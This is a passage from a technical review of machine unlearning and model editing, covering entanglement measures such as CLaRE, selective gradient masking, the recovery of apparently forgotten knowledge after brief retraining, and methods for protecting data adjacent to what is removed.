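The evidence is strongest for weighted gradient ascent, where the models with at least 60% masking clearly outperformed the others, matching the jump in the entanglement measures. For weight divergence regularisation, the average damage followed the expected order, but the standard errors overlapped. RMU did so little damage to any of the models that the fourfold difference was small in absolute terms. The model with 20% masking also did about as well under RMU as the most separated models, which doesn't fit the pattern.

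Wybitul and colleagues caution that they could not change entanglement alone, because masking alters training and may change other properties of the model. Most obviously, masking concentrates knowledge of biology in a few parameters, which could make it easier to remove even if the activations for different topics still overlapped. They also trained only one model at each level of masking. They repeated the unlearning with five random seeds, but this doesn't show how much the results would vary between models trained in the same way.

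Even so, the experiment is much better evidence than a comparison of existing models, which usually also differ in data, size and architecture. The experiment raises the probability that entanglement causes at least some of the damage.

It is less clear how far this applies to linguistic form. Whole articles can be labeled as biology or not, but plural endings occur in articles on every topic, so separating them in the same way would require labels for individual words. The researchers also measured the separation of biology in the final layer, while the model represents plural endings from the first layers on.

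### Predicting where an edit will spread

Editors usually have to work with a finished model, so it would help to know in advance which information an edit is likely to disturb. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, propose a measure called CLaRE. It takes the residual stream at the last token of a fact's subject, in the deepest of the layers that causal tracing finds important for facts. In Llama 3 8B this is layer 9. The entanglement of two facts is the cosine similarity of their vectors:

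$$\text{CLaRE}(i,j) = \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

The researchers compared the CLaRE score with the ripple effects of real edits, meaning unintended changes to other facts. They tested GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 with five editing methods, including ROME and AlphaEdit. For 1,000 pairs of facts per model, they edited one fact and measured how much the model's output scores changed on a question about the other. CLaRE's rank correlation with these changes was between 0.80 and 0.92, and with changes in the probability of the original answer it was between 0.70 and 0.85. GradSim, an older measure based on the similarity of the facts' gradients, reached only 0.31 to 0.69 and needed nearly three times as much computing time and memory.

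These correlations may overstate how well CLaRE would do on ordinary pairs. Baser and colleagues selected pairs that covered a wide range of ripple effects, and a wide range tends to increase a correlation. Their layer-by-layer analysis also gives lower correlations for Llama 3 (0.62 to 0.71) than their main results do (0.80 to 0.88).

We should expect some correlation, because a ROME edit spreads to inputs with similar keys, and facts with similar activations are likely to have similar keys. CLaRE may therefore be a better guide to edits to the MLPs at the subject's position than to removal in general. Baser and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and CLaRE as a diagnostic tool, because they did not use it to improve an edit.

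CLaRE's scores may partly reflect shared wording. The five most entangled facts in GPT-J include Kate Winslet's citizenship and Audrey Hepburn's places of birth, death and burial. All five prompts begin with *The name of the country of citizenship of* or *The place of*, and the vector at the subject's last token can contain information about those words. Rizwan and colleagues found that shared wording made AlphaEdit's side effects more common, so picking it up needn't make CLaRE a worse predictor. But a high score doesn't prove a connection in meaning.

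The measure could be adapted to surface properties. An editor could collect activations for French, Spanish, accents and names, and test most carefully the properties whose directions are closest to the French direction. This would be an easy way to choose what to test, though nobody has shown that closeness predicts damage to linguistic form.

### How quickly the behaviour comes back

An edit with little collateral damage may also have removed very little. Suppressed features returned in the small networks of Samanta and colleagues. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar recovery in full-sized language models, including Yi-6B, a six-billion-parameter model made to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code.

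After a single request to forget some text, gradient ascent lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on it from 78.9% to 65.4%. Brief fine-tuning on the same text brought accuracy back to 76.6%. The effects were larger after 100 successive requests. The table, which gives all results as percentages, also includes a method that trains on random labels and NPO, which penalises the model for assigning high probability to the text it should forget.

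| Method | Learning rate | Forgotten text: after unlearning | Forgotten text: after retraining | Retained text: after unlearning | Retained text: after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.9 | – | 65.5 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000005 | 9.1 | 80.0 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Random labels | 0.000005 | 0.1 | 80.8 | 0.4 | 65.3 |
| NPO | 0.00003 | 37.8 | 57.0 | 37.9 | 45.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00003 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

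At the lower learning rate, the models seemed to have forgotten almost everything, but brief retraining restored their performance on both kinds of text. At the higher rate, gradient ascent caused lasting damage that ruined the whole model. Xu and colleagues define irreversible forgetting as a loss that persists after retraining and affects only the targeted text. None of the Yi-6B runs in their main results met this definition.

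A second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, recovered just as sharply. Gradient ascent on mathematical problems lowered its score on a standard arithmetic test from 80.1% to 0%, and retraining raised it to 83.2%.

To explain why some damage is temporary and some lasts, Xu and colleagues compared each layer's activations before and after unlearning. The main patterns in the activations had mostly survived when performance recovered, but had changed substantially when it didn't. The researchers also argue mathematically that small weight changes near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving features in earlier layers intact.

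A model that recovers after retraining on the forgotten text may be learning it again rather than using information it still had, and accuracy did sometimes exceed the original level. A fair test would give the same retraining to a model that had never seen the material and compare how fast the two improve. Xu and colleagues report that even fine-tuning on unrelated data can restore the original behaviour. This is some evidence against relearning, because it is hard to explain unless much of the original information survived.

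### Separating features in advance or protecting their neighbours

One response to entanglement is to prevent it during training. Selective gradient masking was originally a way to remove an unwanted topic by training a reserved part of the network on it and then deleting that part. Developers have to decide before training starts what might need removing, label the relevant text, and reserve part of the network for it. A company that has downloaded a finished model can't use this method.

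Wybitul and colleagues expect that labeling and masking only a small share of examples throughout training would still separate a topic substantially, because the reserved part also tends to learn related text that isn't masked. Languages are easy to label, since software can identify French documents. But separating French could also prevent the model from sharing grammatical features between French and Spanish, and that sharing may help it with both. Wybitul and colleagues measured damage relative to each model's own starting point, so their comparison leaves out any ability that a model lost through masking.

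Cheng and colleagues instead try to protect related data while changing a finished model. They divide the data into examples to forget, adjacent examples that resemble them, and remote examples. In the first stage, they raise the error on the examples to forget while keeping the error on remote examples constant. This usually raises the error on adjacent examples too. In the second stage, they follow the gradient that lowers the adjacent examples' error, after removing the parts that would change the average error on the other two groups.

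Holding the average error on the forgotten examples constant was not enough. As the model relearned other fish, it began to recognise some aquarium fish again, while its error on the remaining aquarium fish grew and kept the average the same. Cheng and colleagues therefore sort the errors on the forgotten examples, compare them with the sorted errors from the end of the first stage, and penalise any difference.

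With this penalty, accuracy on new pictures of aquarium fish was 2%, compared with 78% on other fish and 81% on everything else. The penalty gave less protection in harder cases. In one, the researchers tried to undo a text classifier's bias toward labelling toxic comments about LGBTQ people as normal. The share of these comments it labelled as normal fell from 78% to 14%, but its accuracy on harmless comments about the same people also fell, from 95% to 86%.

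The fish result also depends on what counts as forgetting. A classifier that had never seen an aquarium fish would probably still classify many of them as fish, because they resemble the others. A model that gets nearly all of them wrong but still recognises other fish must still encode the difference between the two. Cheng and colleagues explicitly aim for the lowest possible performance on the forgotten examples, so their method suppresses the information rather than removing it. They also tested only classifiers, not models that write text.

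Their method doesn't require planning before training, but an editor has to know which data are at risk and have examples of them. A measure such as CLaRE might help find those examples. Surface properties are a further difficulty, because both masking and this kind of protection sort whole examples into groups. In *Les chats dorment*, the plural an editor wants to remove and the meaning they want to keep are in the same example.
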